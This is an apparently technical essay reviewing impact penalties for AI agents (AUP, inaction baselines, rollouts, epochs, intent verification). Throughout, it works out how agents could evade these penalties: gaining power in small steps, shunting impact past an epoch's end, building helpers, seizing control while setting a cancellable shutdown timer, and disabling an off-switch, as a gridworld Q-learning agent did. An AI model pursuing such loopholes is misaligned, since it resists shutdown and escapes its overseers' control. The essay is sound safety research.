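Small disturbances also grow with time. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger slightly changes the weather, which delays someone's conception by a few seconds and so produces a different child. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that in a chaotic world, the simulation that starts with an action and the one that starts with a no-op drift apart whatever the action was, so every action looks drastic. A heavy penalty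 then stops the agent from doing anything, while a lighter one lets it act but doesn't distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one that changes the weather. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it can trace more of the consequences of each action.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed in 2017. The designers would compare how likely each outcome is if the agent acts and if it doesn't, averaging over every disturbance the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing one simulated future with another. Lifting a finger changes which storms happen but hardly changes how likely storms are. The comparison would also catch the agent that gives up a certain 75 for a coin toss between 50 and 100, because it covers how likely each outcome is and not only the average. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew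 of no concrete method that compared probabilities this way.

### A door opened and closed again

Inaction rollouts penalize an agent for what would happen if it stopped acting, but an agent with a plan usually doesn't intend to stop. Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, strangers could come in. In the version in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase.

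In the rollout, which begins just after the agent opens the door, the agent does nothing more, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent therefore receives the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door behind it and the vase survives. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage, so walking off without closing the door adds no penalty, and the agent has no incentive from the penalty to prevent the damage.

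In her other example, an agent driving along a straight road accelerates. From then on, a no-op keeps the car moving at the same speed toward a red light and a pedestrian. The rollout at the moment of accelerating includes hitting the pedestrian, so the agent incurs a penalty for that whether or not it later brakes. When it reaches the light, the default is to run it, so braking departs from the default and probably incurs a penalty of its own.

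AUP penalizes losses of power as well as gains. Suppose an agent needs administrator rights to install a program, and the rights raise its measured power by 10. When it grants itself the rights, it keeps them in the rollout, so the penalty is 10. If it gives them up after the installation, the baseline is now an agent that still has them, so it is penalized another 10. Its total penalty is 20, compared with 10 if it had kept the rights. A penalty meant to discourage power therefore gives the agent a reason to keep power it no longer needs.

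Penalizing only gains would remove the second penalty, but the agent would still be indifferent between keeping the rights and returning them. Giving it a reason to return them requires a baseline that reflects how things were before it gained them. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 going back to the inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Under that baseline, the open door adds to the penalty for as long as it stays open, and the administrator rights do so for as long as the agent keeps them.

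The original problem with the inaction baseline was offsetting, as when the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Vika argues that the task reward should handle this. If the agent earns its reward on every step that the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it off, it has no reason to put it back. She reasons that designers can't list everything an agent shouldn't do, but they already have to define what counts as finishing the task.

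Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for keeping a task finished. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful effects of the state it maintains. Second, many tasks have no end point, and their rewards arrive along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward for a finished task would lose that reward if it were switched off, which works against one of the method's purposes, keeping agents easy to switch off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

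Vika also suggests a hybrid in which the inaction baseline restarts whenever the agent receives its task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline starts from the rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. Between rewards, the agent can still reduce its penalty by closing doors and returning permissions. This only works if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. It also needs a rollout at every restart, since otherwise the agent could set something in motion just before collecting its reward. For gradual power gains, the restarts have the same weakness as the stepwise baseline, because whatever power the agent holds when it receives a reward becomes part of the new baseline.

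Naiff and Goel describe a similar approach in which the agent picks a plan for the next several steps and the designers compare it with doing nothing for the same time. The agent may undo its own effects within that period, and the comparison doesn't cover effects that arrive later. Naiff and Goel don't mind a little undoing over short periods, such as a robot closing the door on its way to buy groceries. They worry more about an agent reversing changes it made long ago, because people may have come to rely on those changes.

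Another way to encourage an agent to return power would be to reduce its total penalty when it does. Naiff and Goel mention an earlier measure that sets the penalty at each step to the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, so moving away adds to the total and moving back subtracts from it. Over a whole run the penalties telescope, and only the distance at the end counts. The agent that hands back its administrator rights would then have a total penalty of zero, but so would an agent that takes control of everything for a year and gives it all back on the last day.

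### The winding road

We have so far assumed that doing nothing is harmless. In Krakovna and colleagues' coffee example, the agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing is harmful. The agent is also penalized for steering, because at each bend it is compared with an agent that doesn't turn the wheel and runs off the road.

Suppose a car on the road has a value of 100 for some goal and a wrecked car has a value of 0. Without a rollout, turning the wheel at a bend makes a difference of 100 compared with doing nothing, so every bend incurs a penalty of 100. Now suppose the car can go straight for three steps after each turn before it needs steering again. In the rollout after the turn, the agent does nothing, so the car is fine for three steps and then crashes. With a discount weight of 0.9, those three steps have a combined weight of 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, so the penalty for each bend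 is about 27. Over a hundred bends the penalties total about 2,700, even though the agent has only kept the car on the road, and the only way to avoid them all is to let go of the wheel.

A fixed window gives a different wrong answer. If the designers compare the two simulations at a single moment four steps later, both cars are wrecks, so turning the wheel carries no penalty, and neither does almost anything else. If the agent uses a straight stretch to buy a company by phone, raising its measured power from 100 to 200, the comparison four steps later is still between two wrecks. With the discounted rollout and three steps left before the crash, the penalty for the purchase is 27 instead of 100. An agent whose simulated futures all end in the same disaster can gain power with little or no penalty, and this happens more often as the fixed window gets longer.

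Any job that needs constant attention, such as running a power grid or a patient's ventilator, has the same problem as driving. Lindner and colleagues say that designers have to find safe defaults for such tasks before they can use impact penalties on them. They add that the inaction baseline does not solve this when the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving at the start.

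### A better default than doing nothing

Turner responds to the driving problem in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, arguing that the stepwise comparison is fine but the rollout needs a more suitable policy than repeated no-ops. The mathematics allows this, since *(In)action rollouts* defines the simulated stretch for any fixed policy, including doing nothing. A rollout that follows the road would compare two cars that both stay on it, so steering would carry no penalty and spilling coffee would be penalized again.

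Choosing the policy is hard. An expert could write one by hand for each job, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and isn't always possible. Writing it by hand also gives up much of the appeal of these penalties, which were supposed to work without anyone specifying good behavior for each setting. When a commenter asked why the baseline shouldn't reflect what ought to happen, Vika answered that this usually takes human input specific to the environment. She wants the baseline only to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, whereas Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. These requirements conflict on the winding road, where the default outcome is a crash.

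They also suggest letting the agent follow its own current policy in the rollout. Under the no-op rule, they point out, an agent may jump but can't plan its landing, because the simulation freezes it in mid-air. If the rollout included the rest of the agent's plan, the jumping agent would land, and the agent at the front door would close it. For power, though, the result depends on whether the baseline simulation follows the same policy.

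Suppose both simulations follow the agent's policy, which is to sign the five-step contract at the first opportunity. If the agent signs now, it reaches 100 after five more steps. If it waits a step and then signs, it reaches 100 one step later. The two simulations differ by 1 after five steps and don't differ at all after six. The rollout penalty for the contract, previously 5.85, is now almost zero, because power that the agent was going to take anyway has become part of the default.

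Lindner and colleagues would keep the no-op for the baseline and simulate the agent's policy only after its action. This penalizes gradual gains too much. On the ten-step walk to a prize worth 100, the simulation would follow each step with the rest of the walk, so each step would be penalized for all the gain still to come. The ten penalties add up to 53.4, for a total rise of 9.6. An agent that made the same gain in one step would be penalized for it once. The total penalty would then depend on how many steps the plan takes, which the telescoping sum had avoided.

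Turner, commenting on Vika's post, proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at every step. Such a policy might keep a car on the road without being able to buy companies. The agent would then be penalized for going beyond what the dumber policy would do. But someone has to train that policy, decide how capable it should be, and check that it can handle situations that only a cleverer agent would get into. If the clever agent has driven up a mountain pass that the dumber policy can't handle, the default again leads to a crash.

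Deferring to a human could also serve as the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for a setting in which an agent can hand any decision to a human, with an agent that always does so as the reference point. Kosoy meant this reference point for judging an agent's performance, not its impact, but it would fit the winding road if a human driver were sitting ready beside the agent. It fits less well for an agent that acts a thousand times a second or does work no human can take over.

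*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the risky actions of AI agents as an insurer would, ties the default to the action. For each action the agent intends, a contract specifies a "minimal-authority safe default", the least committing action that still serves the same purpose. If an agent is about to send a payment, for example, the default might be to prepare the payment for someone else to approve. The contract fixes these pairs in advance, so an operator can't look at the price and then pick whichever default makes it lowest, as they could with a freely chosen baseline.

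This comparison is an incomplete measure of power because the default shares the action's intention. If the intention is to gain control of something, the comparison covers only the difference between a bold way of gaining it and a cautious one. The paper's definition of a priced action also leaves out changes that the agent can undo by itself, for free and at once, within limits set by the contract. An agent that can drop its administrator rights at any moment would therefore not be charged for holding them. Somebody also has to write a sensible default for every action in every situation, which for an agent with a broad job is close to writing down how to do the job safely.

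Many designers still use the no-op as the default policy. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise inaction baseline, citing Krakovna and Turner, and penalizes only the effects it classifies as negative. Even with a perfect default policy, a rollout predicts only what happens if the agent itself stops acting, and an agent can get around that by building a helper that keeps acting without it.

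## The 2018 proposal: one penalty budget for a whole epoch

The rollout windows described so far miss some growth because their end moves forward whenever the agent takes a step. Turner's first version of AUP, proposed in the September 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, uses a fixed end date instead. The designers pick the date, measure the agent's power on that date, and allow the agent a fixed amount of change before it. Turner calls the time up to the date an *epoch* and suggests 100 years, far longer than designers would want the agent to plan ahead.

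### Two penalties and a paperclip

Attainable utility works slightly differently here than in the 2019 formula. Each goal gives part of the agent's history a score between 0 and 1, and attainable utility is the best score the agent could expect over the next m steps, without discounting, where m is at least the length of the epoch. An agent that has been switched off scores 0 on every goal. The auxiliary goals are all the goals a computer program could express, with simpler programs weighted more heavily. Nobody could compute this, so Turner used simple goals in his gridworlds, such as reaching a particular arrangement of the board.

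The designers calculate two penalties for each action. For the *long-term penalty*, they compare the attainable utility an agent would have at the end date if it took the action and then did nothing with what it would have if it did nothing from the start. The penalty is the weighted average of the absolute differences across all the goals. For the *immediate penalty*, they compare attainable utility right after the action instead.

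Only the larger of the two penalties counts against the budget. Turner gives the example of a temporary self-improvement, which might wear off before the end date and so not show up in the long-term penalty. An agent could still hide some impact in the smaller penalty, but Turner notes that halving the budget solves this, since the two penalties never add up to more than twice the larger one.

To give the penalties a scale, Turner imagines a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, when the agent sends it a signal. The immediate penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*. The designers allow the agent N of these units, and the agent scores each plan like this:

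score = task utility − (sum of penalties) / (N × unit)

Task utility also lies between 0 and 1, so a scaled penalty above 1 outweighs anything the agent could gain. To stop the agent from inflating the unit, Turner therefore gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise it. He also suggests calculating the unit for fifty similar small actions at every step and keeping the smallest non-zero value found so far, so that the unit can never rise.

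One of his examples has a budget of one unit, worth 0.5. The agent can knock over a paint bucket, which is its task, or enter a closet through a one-way door. It has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket rules out only the unpainted floor, so the penalty is 1/4, or 1/2 after scaling, and the agent is left with 1/2. Entering the closet rules out two goals and uses the whole budget without accomplishing the task, so the agent spills the paint and then stops.

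Penalties accumulate over an epoch. Turner explains why with a button that carries a scaled penalty of 0.1 per press and gives an expected 0.5 of task utility. An agent that counted only future penalties would find another press worthwhile after every failure, so it would keep pressing for as long as it kept failing. The corrected version deducts all penalties since the start of the epoch from any plan that involves acting, but deducts nothing from a plan to do nothing. After ten failed presses the accumulated penalty is 1, and stopping is better than any plan to continue. The total resets to zero when the epoch ends.

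### The door and the chair

Turner illustrates the long-term penalty with an agent that plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. For opening the door, the designers compare doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and doing nothing for two. For walking, they compare opening the door and doing nothing for two steps with opening it, walking and doing nothing for one. For sitting down, they compare opening the door, walking and doing nothing for one step with the complete plan.

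He gives no numbers, but some made-up ones for a single goal show how the penalties add up.

| What the agent does before it starts waiting | Attainable utility at the end date | Charge for the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | none |
| Opens the door | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Opens the door and walks | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Opens the door, walks and sits | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The charges come to 0.07, while the complete plan differs from doing nothing by 0.05. The total can never be less than that difference, because the state that the designers reach by simulating one action is the baseline for the next. Write Aⱼ for the attainable utility at the end date if the agent carries out the first j actions of its plan and then waits. The charge for action j is |Aⱼ − Aⱼ₋₁|, and for a plan of n actions:

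|A₁ − A₀| + |A₂ − A₁| + … + |Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁| ≥ |Aₙ − A₀|

This is the triangle inequality, meaning that a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the direct one. It holds because every term refers to the same date, which isn't true with a moving window.

Doing nothing incurs no penalty and has a utility of at least 0, and no plan has a utility above 1, so the agent acts only while its past and expected future penalties total at most N units. If doing nothing would already yield a task utility of 0.4, the agent will use at most 0.6 of its penalty budget. At the end date, its attainable utility, averaged over the goals, is therefore within N units of what it would have been if the agent had done nothing throughout the epoch.

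Under the 2019 formula, the agent that accepted 695 offers worth 1% each multiplied its power by a thousand for a total penalty of about 6.9λ. Under the 2018 proposal, suppose the unit is 0.0001, N is 100, and the agent's attainable utility starts at 0.001. The budget of N units is then 0.01. The agent can accept about 240 of the 1% offers before the budget runs out, which raises its attainable utility to 0.011. It can't accept a single thousandfold offer, because the penalty would be 0.999. Splitting a gain into small steps doesn't reduce the total penalty here, because the penalty for each step depends on the absolute size of the gain, not its size relative to the agent's current power.

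### Finer steps

Turner anticipated the worry that the penalty would be too lenient at almost any step length. Suppose designers find that the penalties look right with steps of, say, a minute, and then divide each minute into seconds. By the triangle inequality, the penalties for the sixty seconds add up to at least the penalty for the minute. The impact unit is still the penalty for a single action, so the scaled total can't fall either. In the example above, a robot with one action called "go and sit" would get a penalty of 0.05, while a robot that has to open the door, walk and sit would get 0.07.

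Some readers wanted a penalty that didn't depend on step length. Turner wrote that penalizing the difference made by the whole plan would come closer to this, but the agent would no longer be *dynamically consistent*, meaning its judgment of a plan would change as it carried the plan out. He proved that his version is consistent as long as the unit stays constant.

The argument about finer steps works for the long-term penalty but not for the immediate one, which is not measured at a common date. Take the fifty-step contract from the previous section, with a horizon of 1,000 steps and a single goal of spending as many steps as possible in the position that the contract leads to. An agent that signs instead of waiting is one step ahead, so its immediate penalty is 0.001. It incurs no penalty while the contract matures. Finer measurement lowers the penalty here, because if the designers measured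 in blocks of ten steps, the agent would be ten steps ahead at the end of the first block and its penalty would be 0.010.

This does no harm if the contract matures within the epoch. On the end date, an agent that never signed would still need 51 steps to reach the position, so the long-term penalty is 0.051 and the agent incurs that instead. But for power that disappears before the end date, only the immediate penalty applies, and the triangle inequality gives no guarantee in that case.

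### When the bound holds

The agent's model of the world needs to be accurate, because the agent is penalized only for changes that the model predicts. If an action has an effect that the model didn't predict, the agent is never penalized for it, because by the next step the effect is part of what happens if the agent waits. Turner thought an agent with a bad model was unlikely to have a large impact unless designers put it near the means to do so. That seems plausible for a confused agent, but less so for one whose model is mostly accurate and wrong in one important place.

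The penalty also misses power gained by luck, because the designers average over possible outcomes before they compare, as in the coin-toss example. The bound therefore limits the agent's expected power at the end date, not its power in every outcome.

The unit also has to be greater than zero. If making a paperclip would change nothing, the unit is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so Turner gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01. He suggests that the agent report this when it happens so that its operators can take it offline.

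Finally, the bound covers only one epoch. When the epoch ends, the budget resets and the baseline becomes whatever the agent has achieved by then. With a budget of 0.01 per epoch, an agent could go from 0 to 1 on the scale in 100 epochs, which is 10,000 years if an epoch is a century but 100 days if it is a day. The budget has the same weakness as a per-step cap, because gains can still add up from one epoch to the next.

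Even E budgets is not a firm limit, because the gap between acting and not acting can keep growing after the end date. Suppose the agent signs the fifty-step contract on the last step of the epoch. It is one step ahead at the end date and receives a penalty of 0.001. In the next epoch, the contract matures while the agent does nothing, and the remaining 0.050 goes unpenalized. If the agent had signed at least 51 steps before the end, the penalty would have been the full 0.051.

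### Waiting for the end of the epoch

Turner listed this problem himself. As the end date approaches, the penalty captures less and less of the long-term impact, and he asked how far agents would put off impactful actions as a result. An agent that plans only to the end of the epoch has no use for power that arrives afterwards, so it wouldn't sign the contract for the position alone. But if signing also got it parts it needed for its present task, it would have a reason to sign as late as it could while still finishing the task on time, and its later self would get the position with almost no penalty.

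He also lists *impact shunting*, in which the agent uses some mechanism, such as a long enough conveyor belt, to delay an impact until after the epoch or even after the horizon. If the agent could still rescue the vase at the end date, the long-term penalty is zero, and the vase breaks in the next epoch without penalty.

Attainable utility does cover some delayed effects. If the contract offer were about to lapse, signing on the last step would incur a penalty of 0.950, because an agent that signs could expect 950 steps in the position and an agent that waits could expect none. The gap at the end of the epoch is widest when the agent could also have acted later, or could still undo what it has started.

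Turner thinks an agent that tried to avoid this problem by always looking a full epoch ahead, so that the end never came closer, would be dynamically inconsistent. It would judge an action today by its effects up to one date and tomorrow by its effects up to a later one. Making the epoch infinitely long doesn't work either, because he expects that the long-term effect of making a paperclip would then shrink to zero in the real world, and an agent with a unit of zero does nothing.

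Turner also suggests that the operators commit in advance to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again, though he asks how far one can trust this. The commitment would probably catch an agent that sits still for 99 years, but an agent could avoid this by staying busy with harmless work and saving one important action for the end.

Turner's experiments produced a mild form of delay. In one gridworld, the agent has to reach a goal without running over a moving dog. Stopping in the dog's path would have an impact, so stepping there early is heavily penalized. The agent therefore waited until near the end of its plan, when little or no time remained in which it could be assumed to stand still. Turner wrote that people had predicted early on that his agents would avoid plans during which a pause would be harmful. None of his seven gridworlds was designed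 to test whether small gains in power add up, so the evidence for the bound is its derivation.

### Harmless plans that start badly

The dog is one case of a more general weakness Turner listed, that some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps. He found that agents seem to need a somewhat roundabout approach to carry out such plans. A reader of the post gave the example of a nuclear reactor. Building it and then adding the safety features incurs a much larger penalty than doing so in the opposite order, even though the result is the same.

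Suppose an unsafe reactor would lower attainable utility at the end date by 0.03 and a safe one by 0.01, while the safety features alone change nothing. An agent that builds the reactor first is penalized 0.03, then another 0.02 when the safety features reduce the loss to 0.01, for a total of 0.05. An agent that builds the safety features first is penalized 0.01. The reader found it strange and dangerous for a safety measure to penalize the two orders so differently. Turner defended the difference because, if the safety features come first, people can switch off the agent at any point in its plan without causing a disaster.

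Turner's defence is reasonable for a reactor, where a safe order exists, but the reader's other example, driving on a highway, has no safe order. Turner answered that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action, but the car would be a helper that keeps acting while the agent is idle.

### An agent that sets its own timer

A commenter also imagined an agent that could seize control at any time, while people were about to put it in a box where it could do much less. Under the 2019 formula, seizing control would incur little penalty, because an agent that waited one step could still do it on the next. Turner replied that the long-term penalty covers this case. An agent that did nothing would be in the box by the end date, so the comparison is between an agent in control and an agent in a box.

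The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which people will shut the agent down in 100 steps. In a single action, the agent seizes control and adds a timer to its own code that will irreversibly shut it down after 100 steps. The agent is off on the end date whether or not it acted, so its attainable utility is 0 either way. The long-term penalty is therefore zero, leaving only the immediate penalty.

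Turner called this case trickier and gave three answers. If the agent is certain that it will be shut down, making a paperclip has no long-term effect, so the unit is zero and the agent does nothing. If the unit isn't zero, he expected the immediate penalty to be large, because an agent pursuing one of the auxiliary goals would undo the timer after seizing control. He granted that somebody might find a version in which the immediate penalty isn't large, and he relied on an extra rule, intent verification, for those cases.

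His first answer works only if the agent is certain it will be shut down. If the agent thinks a shutdown is 99% likely, the unit is small but not zero. The agent could then give its timer a 1% chance of failing, so that the agent is as likely to be running on the end date as if it had done nothing. The long-term penalty would again be close to zero.

The second answer depends on details that neither of them specified. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps and each goal's score is the share of those steps the agent spends in control. The table gives the immediate penalty.

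| Could the agent seize control one step later instead? | Could it cancel the timer? | Immediate charge |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.899 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.001 |
| No | No | 0.100 |
| No | Yes | 1.000 |

If the timer is irreversible, as the commenter specified, the agent incurs a large penalty for setting it, because it gets 100 steps of control when it could have had 999 by waiting one step. The penalty is also large if this is the agent's only chance to seize control, as Turner expected. The danger arises when the agent could seize control at any time and could cancel the timer. Setting the timer then gains it only a one-step head start, so the penalty is 0.001. If the agent never cancels the timer, it gets 100 steps in control for that small penalty, and the long-term penalty never registers them.

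Turner had already addressed this earlier in the exchange, arguing that even one extra step of control is worth far more than the energy in a paperclip. With a unit of 0.00001 and a budget of ten units, the charge of 0.001 is ten times the budget, so the agent would refrain. With a unit of 0.0005, the charge is a fifth of the budget, so the agent could go ahead. A longer horizon reduces the value of both the head start and the paperclip's energy, so the horizon alone doesn't determine which is larger. Turner's estimate seems likely to be right for control of the whole world. It is less obvious for smaller gains in power, such as an agent getting hold of a few more servers, and he gave no proof for either case.

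### Intent verification

Turner's rule for such cases is to check that each action serves the agent's task, because an agent that is only trying to do its task has no reason to set a timer on itself. For each action, the designers calculate the best task utility the agent could still achieve by the end of the epoch after taking it, and compare this with the best it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. If the first value isn't strictly higher, the action gets a penalty of 1.01, and the agent never takes it.

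Turner intended the rule to cover other tricks too. An agent might build a device that shows it whatever observations each auxiliary goal rewards, so that its attainable utilities never appear to change while it pursues its task without limit. Or it might take early steps to soften people's reactions to a later plan, which would reduce the later penalty. He expected that, with fine enough steps, all of these strategies would include at least one action that doesn't help the task.

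The timer shows why the steps have to be small. If setting the timer is a separate action, the rule forbids it because it does nothing for the task. If the agent can seize control and set a cancellable timer in one action, the rule allows it, because the action as a whole advances the task. For coarse actions, Turner suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent may only follow the best plan for its task, or one close to it, and must stop when the plan becomes too impactful. The timer would probably fail this test, because seizing control without one serves the task at least as well. But the stricter rule also prevents the agent from choosing a gentler way to do its task, and Turner thought that even the milder rule might be too strict.

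Another commenter found a problem in worlds where everything is predictable and the agent could carry out its plan at any time. The agent could wait a step and do just as well, so acting now doesn't strictly improve its prospects, and the rule forbids every action until the last moment at which the plan can still succeed. Turner agreed, though he didn't expect such worlds to be common. Since penalties are also weaker near the end of an epoch, this delay pushes the agent to act when the long-term penalty captures least.

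One critic argued that any plan short of the best one for the task must include steps that set the task back, if the plan is divided finely enough. For example, an agent that makes coffee and takes care not to hurt a baby on the way loses a little time. If the rule forbids every step that sets the task back, it can't distinguish this agent from one that spends time disguising its impact. Turner replied that the rule only requires a step to be better than doing nothing, which a step can be without being the best. He added that an agent that hurt the baby would probably be shut off, so taking care serves its task anyway. He said the extent to which gentle plans can pass the rule remained an open question.

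His main defence was that nobody had yet found a way around intent verification, and he wrote that he didn't claim the method was safe for an AI system with general human-level abilities. The bound on accumulation within an epoch is proved, given its conditions, but it is a conjecture that the agent can't exploit what the bound leaves out, such as power it holds for a while but loses before the end date.

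## An off-switch due in a few turns: comparing with one turn of inaction

One of Turner's seven gridworlds from 2018 was about the agent's own shutdown. The agent has to reach a goal square and can disable an off-switch on the way. It shuts down unless it disables the switch within two turns, as Turner restated the rule that December in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The goal is more than two turns away, so the agent can reach it only by disabling the switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone.

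*Towards a New Impact Measure* reports different results for two versions of Turner's agent. The planning agent, which could simulate a plan to its end, did not disable the off-switch, but the version that learned by tabular Q-learning did. A Q-table holds the value of acting now and the value of waiting one turn, so the Q-learning agent could not compare the results of a longer wait.

Turner and colleagues explained the failure in 2019 with an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. An agent gets the full 250 whether it disables the switch on the first turn or waits one turn and disables it on the second. Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling it on the first turn at 1. By their own definitions it should be 0, since the agent is also on during the turn it waits, but either figure is small compared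 with 250.

If the agent waits on the second turn, it is shut down. The same one-step comparison now gives 250 for disabling the switch and 1 for waiting, a difference of 249. An agent that intends to disable the switch therefore avoids almost the whole penalty by doing it one turn early.

The remedy is the inaction rollout. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner compares disabling the switch and then waiting four turns with waiting five turns. By the end the first agent is on and the second is off, so the whole 250 counts. Turner and colleagues ran their planning agents' simulations up to the ninth step and found that the length hardly mattered as long as it covered the relevant events. These were their results in the off-switch level:

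| Baseline | Changes that count | Simulated waiting | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | To the ninth step | Left alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | One step | Disabled unless λ > 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | To the ninth step | Disabled |
| Inaction | Gains and losses | To the ninth step | Left alone |
| Starting state | Gains and losses | To the ninth step | Disabled unless λ > 1 |

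The starting state is a poor comparison here because the agent is on in that state and can still reach the switch, so staying on doesn't count as a gain. The two agents that left the switch alone when λ was above 1 did so only because the penalty for ending the episode outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every starting-state penalty they tried. They thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Penalty strength may explain part of the disagreement, since Turner and colleagues used only one strength, while Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of several. They also note that their pattern for gains and losses doesn't hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

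It is also unclear what the level tests. One commenter pointed out that the switch could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or merely an obstacle, which it should remove. A penalty on gains in power applies equally to both, and the agent has no way to distinguish them in the gridworld.

### Five versions of the formula

In February 2020 Turner revised the formula for agents much more capable than people. He started from the 2019 penalty with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is activated and 0 otherwise. He thought this was a pretty good proxy for power, since an agent is more likely to stay on if it has resources and nobody can switch it off.

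He also suggested that the designers use a longer wait, comparing what the agent can attain after acting and then waiting a week with what it can attain after only waiting a week. He thought this seemed to penalize all the classic disaster scenarios. But if a shutdown is due in eight days and the agent could stop it on the last day, an agent that only waits a week can still stop it, so stopping it today incurs almost no penalty.

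All five of his equations compare the agent's action with one step of inaction, and none includes the longer wait. Each version after the first fixes a fault in the one before.

The first fault is that a clever agent could become far better at its own task without becoming any better at the auxiliary goal. Turner's example is a machine that watches the agent and holds it to its original chance of survival whenever it starts pursuing survival for its own sake. Measured power would then stay flat however much power the agent gained. *Equation 2* therefore uses the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal, which Turner had suggested in 2018. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, and the new measure would register any improvement in its ability to do that task.

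Equation 3 leaves out immediate reward and compares only what the agent could attain from the next state on. Equation 2 uses Q-values, which include the reward for the current action, so it penalizes the agent for earning any reward. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that leaving out immediate reward is safe only if grabbing it is safe.

*Equation 4* changes the denominator to the *disadvantage of inaction*, the amount the agent loses by waiting one step instead of making its best move. If waiting is the best move, the denominator is zero and the agent waits. Turner thought it was backwards that the old denominator penalized the same gain less if the agent was more powerful. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible score just by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power from people. He also pointed out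 that confining a superintelligent agent to a box would barely lower what it could attain, so the changes that matter might look tiny.

*Equation 5* penalizes only increases. Turner wanted the agent to be free to follow mild plans, and a mild plan often lowers what the agent could attain for its task, since it passes up better opportunities. The agent also shouldn't pay for using up an opportunity that can only be taken once. With V for attainable utility on the agent's own task, s′ for the state after acting and s″ for the state after one no-op, the penalty is:

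λ × max(V(s′) − V(s″), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

If outcomes are random, both values in the numerator are averages.

Turner admitted that the one-step comparison still had the weakness the off-switch level had exposed. He wrote that if the designers are going to shut the agent down in five minutes, the agent gets roughly zero penalty for preventing that. He thought the new denominator helped, because the loss from waiting one step is just as small, so the ratio of penalty to loss doesn't go to zero.

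### A charge that counts steps

In the ten-step walk to a prize, reaching the prize is now the agent's own task, and the agent earns nothing until it gets there. Waiting a step is worth γV(s), as before, so the denominator is (1 − γ)V(s). A step towards the prize raises attainable utility from V(s) to V(s)/γ, so the numerator is (1 − γ)V(s)/γ. The ratio is therefore 1/γ, and the penalty is λ/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 1.01λ per step and 10.1λ for the walk. Turner wrote that the penalty is generally at most λ, which is right except for the factor 1/γ. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If the agent earned 10,000 per step at the end instead of 1, making the prize worth a million instead of 100, the total penalty for the walk would still be about 10.1λ.

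The same cancellation happens in worlds that change by themselves. If the agent's best action and the no-op both earn nothing immediately, the denominator is always γ times the numerator. A step that achieves only half as much as the best one is penalized half as much, so the penalty measures how close the agent stays to its best plan, not how much that plan achieves.

The table compares the walk with the earlier thousandfold offer, which lapses if the agent waits.

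| | One step of the walk | All ten steps | The thousandfold offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 2 | 0.0101λ | 0.101λ | 999λ |
| Equation 3 | 0.0102λ | 0.102λ | 1,009λ |
| Equations 4 and 5 | 1.01λ | 10.1λ | 1.01λ |

The new denominator makes the penalty for the walk 99 times larger and the penalty for the offer about a thousand times smaller. It also reverses the effect of splitting a gain. Under the 2019 formula, making the thousandfold gain in 695 small steps drew a far smaller penalty than making it in a single jump. Under equation 5, the small steps draw a total penalty of about 702λ, while the single jump draws 1.01λ. An agent with a choice would save up its gains and make them in as few actions as possible, and designers tend to fear such sudden leaps most.

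An agent whose best move is to disable the off-switch receives a penalty of λ/γ, the same as for any other step, such as one across the room. This holds even on the last turn, when the agent will be switched off if it doesn't act. Under the one-step comparison of 2019, disabling the switch drew a large penalty only on that last turn.

Turner tested equation 5 in the off-switch level. Under equation 1, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Under equation 5, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, so a penalty an eighth as strong was enough to stop it. He noted that under equation 5 the agent was no longer penalized for finishing the level, and that the whole penalty came from following its best plan up to that point.

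A threshold of 0.125 fits a path with seven or eight steps, each penalized by about λ, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If so, the agent left the switch alone because the path was long, and a level with half as many steps would need about twice the λ. An agent that refuses any task of more than a few steps would also get the best possible result on this level, so I would count success here as weak evidence that the formula discourages resisting shutdown in particular.

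### Lowering the penalty until the agent is useful

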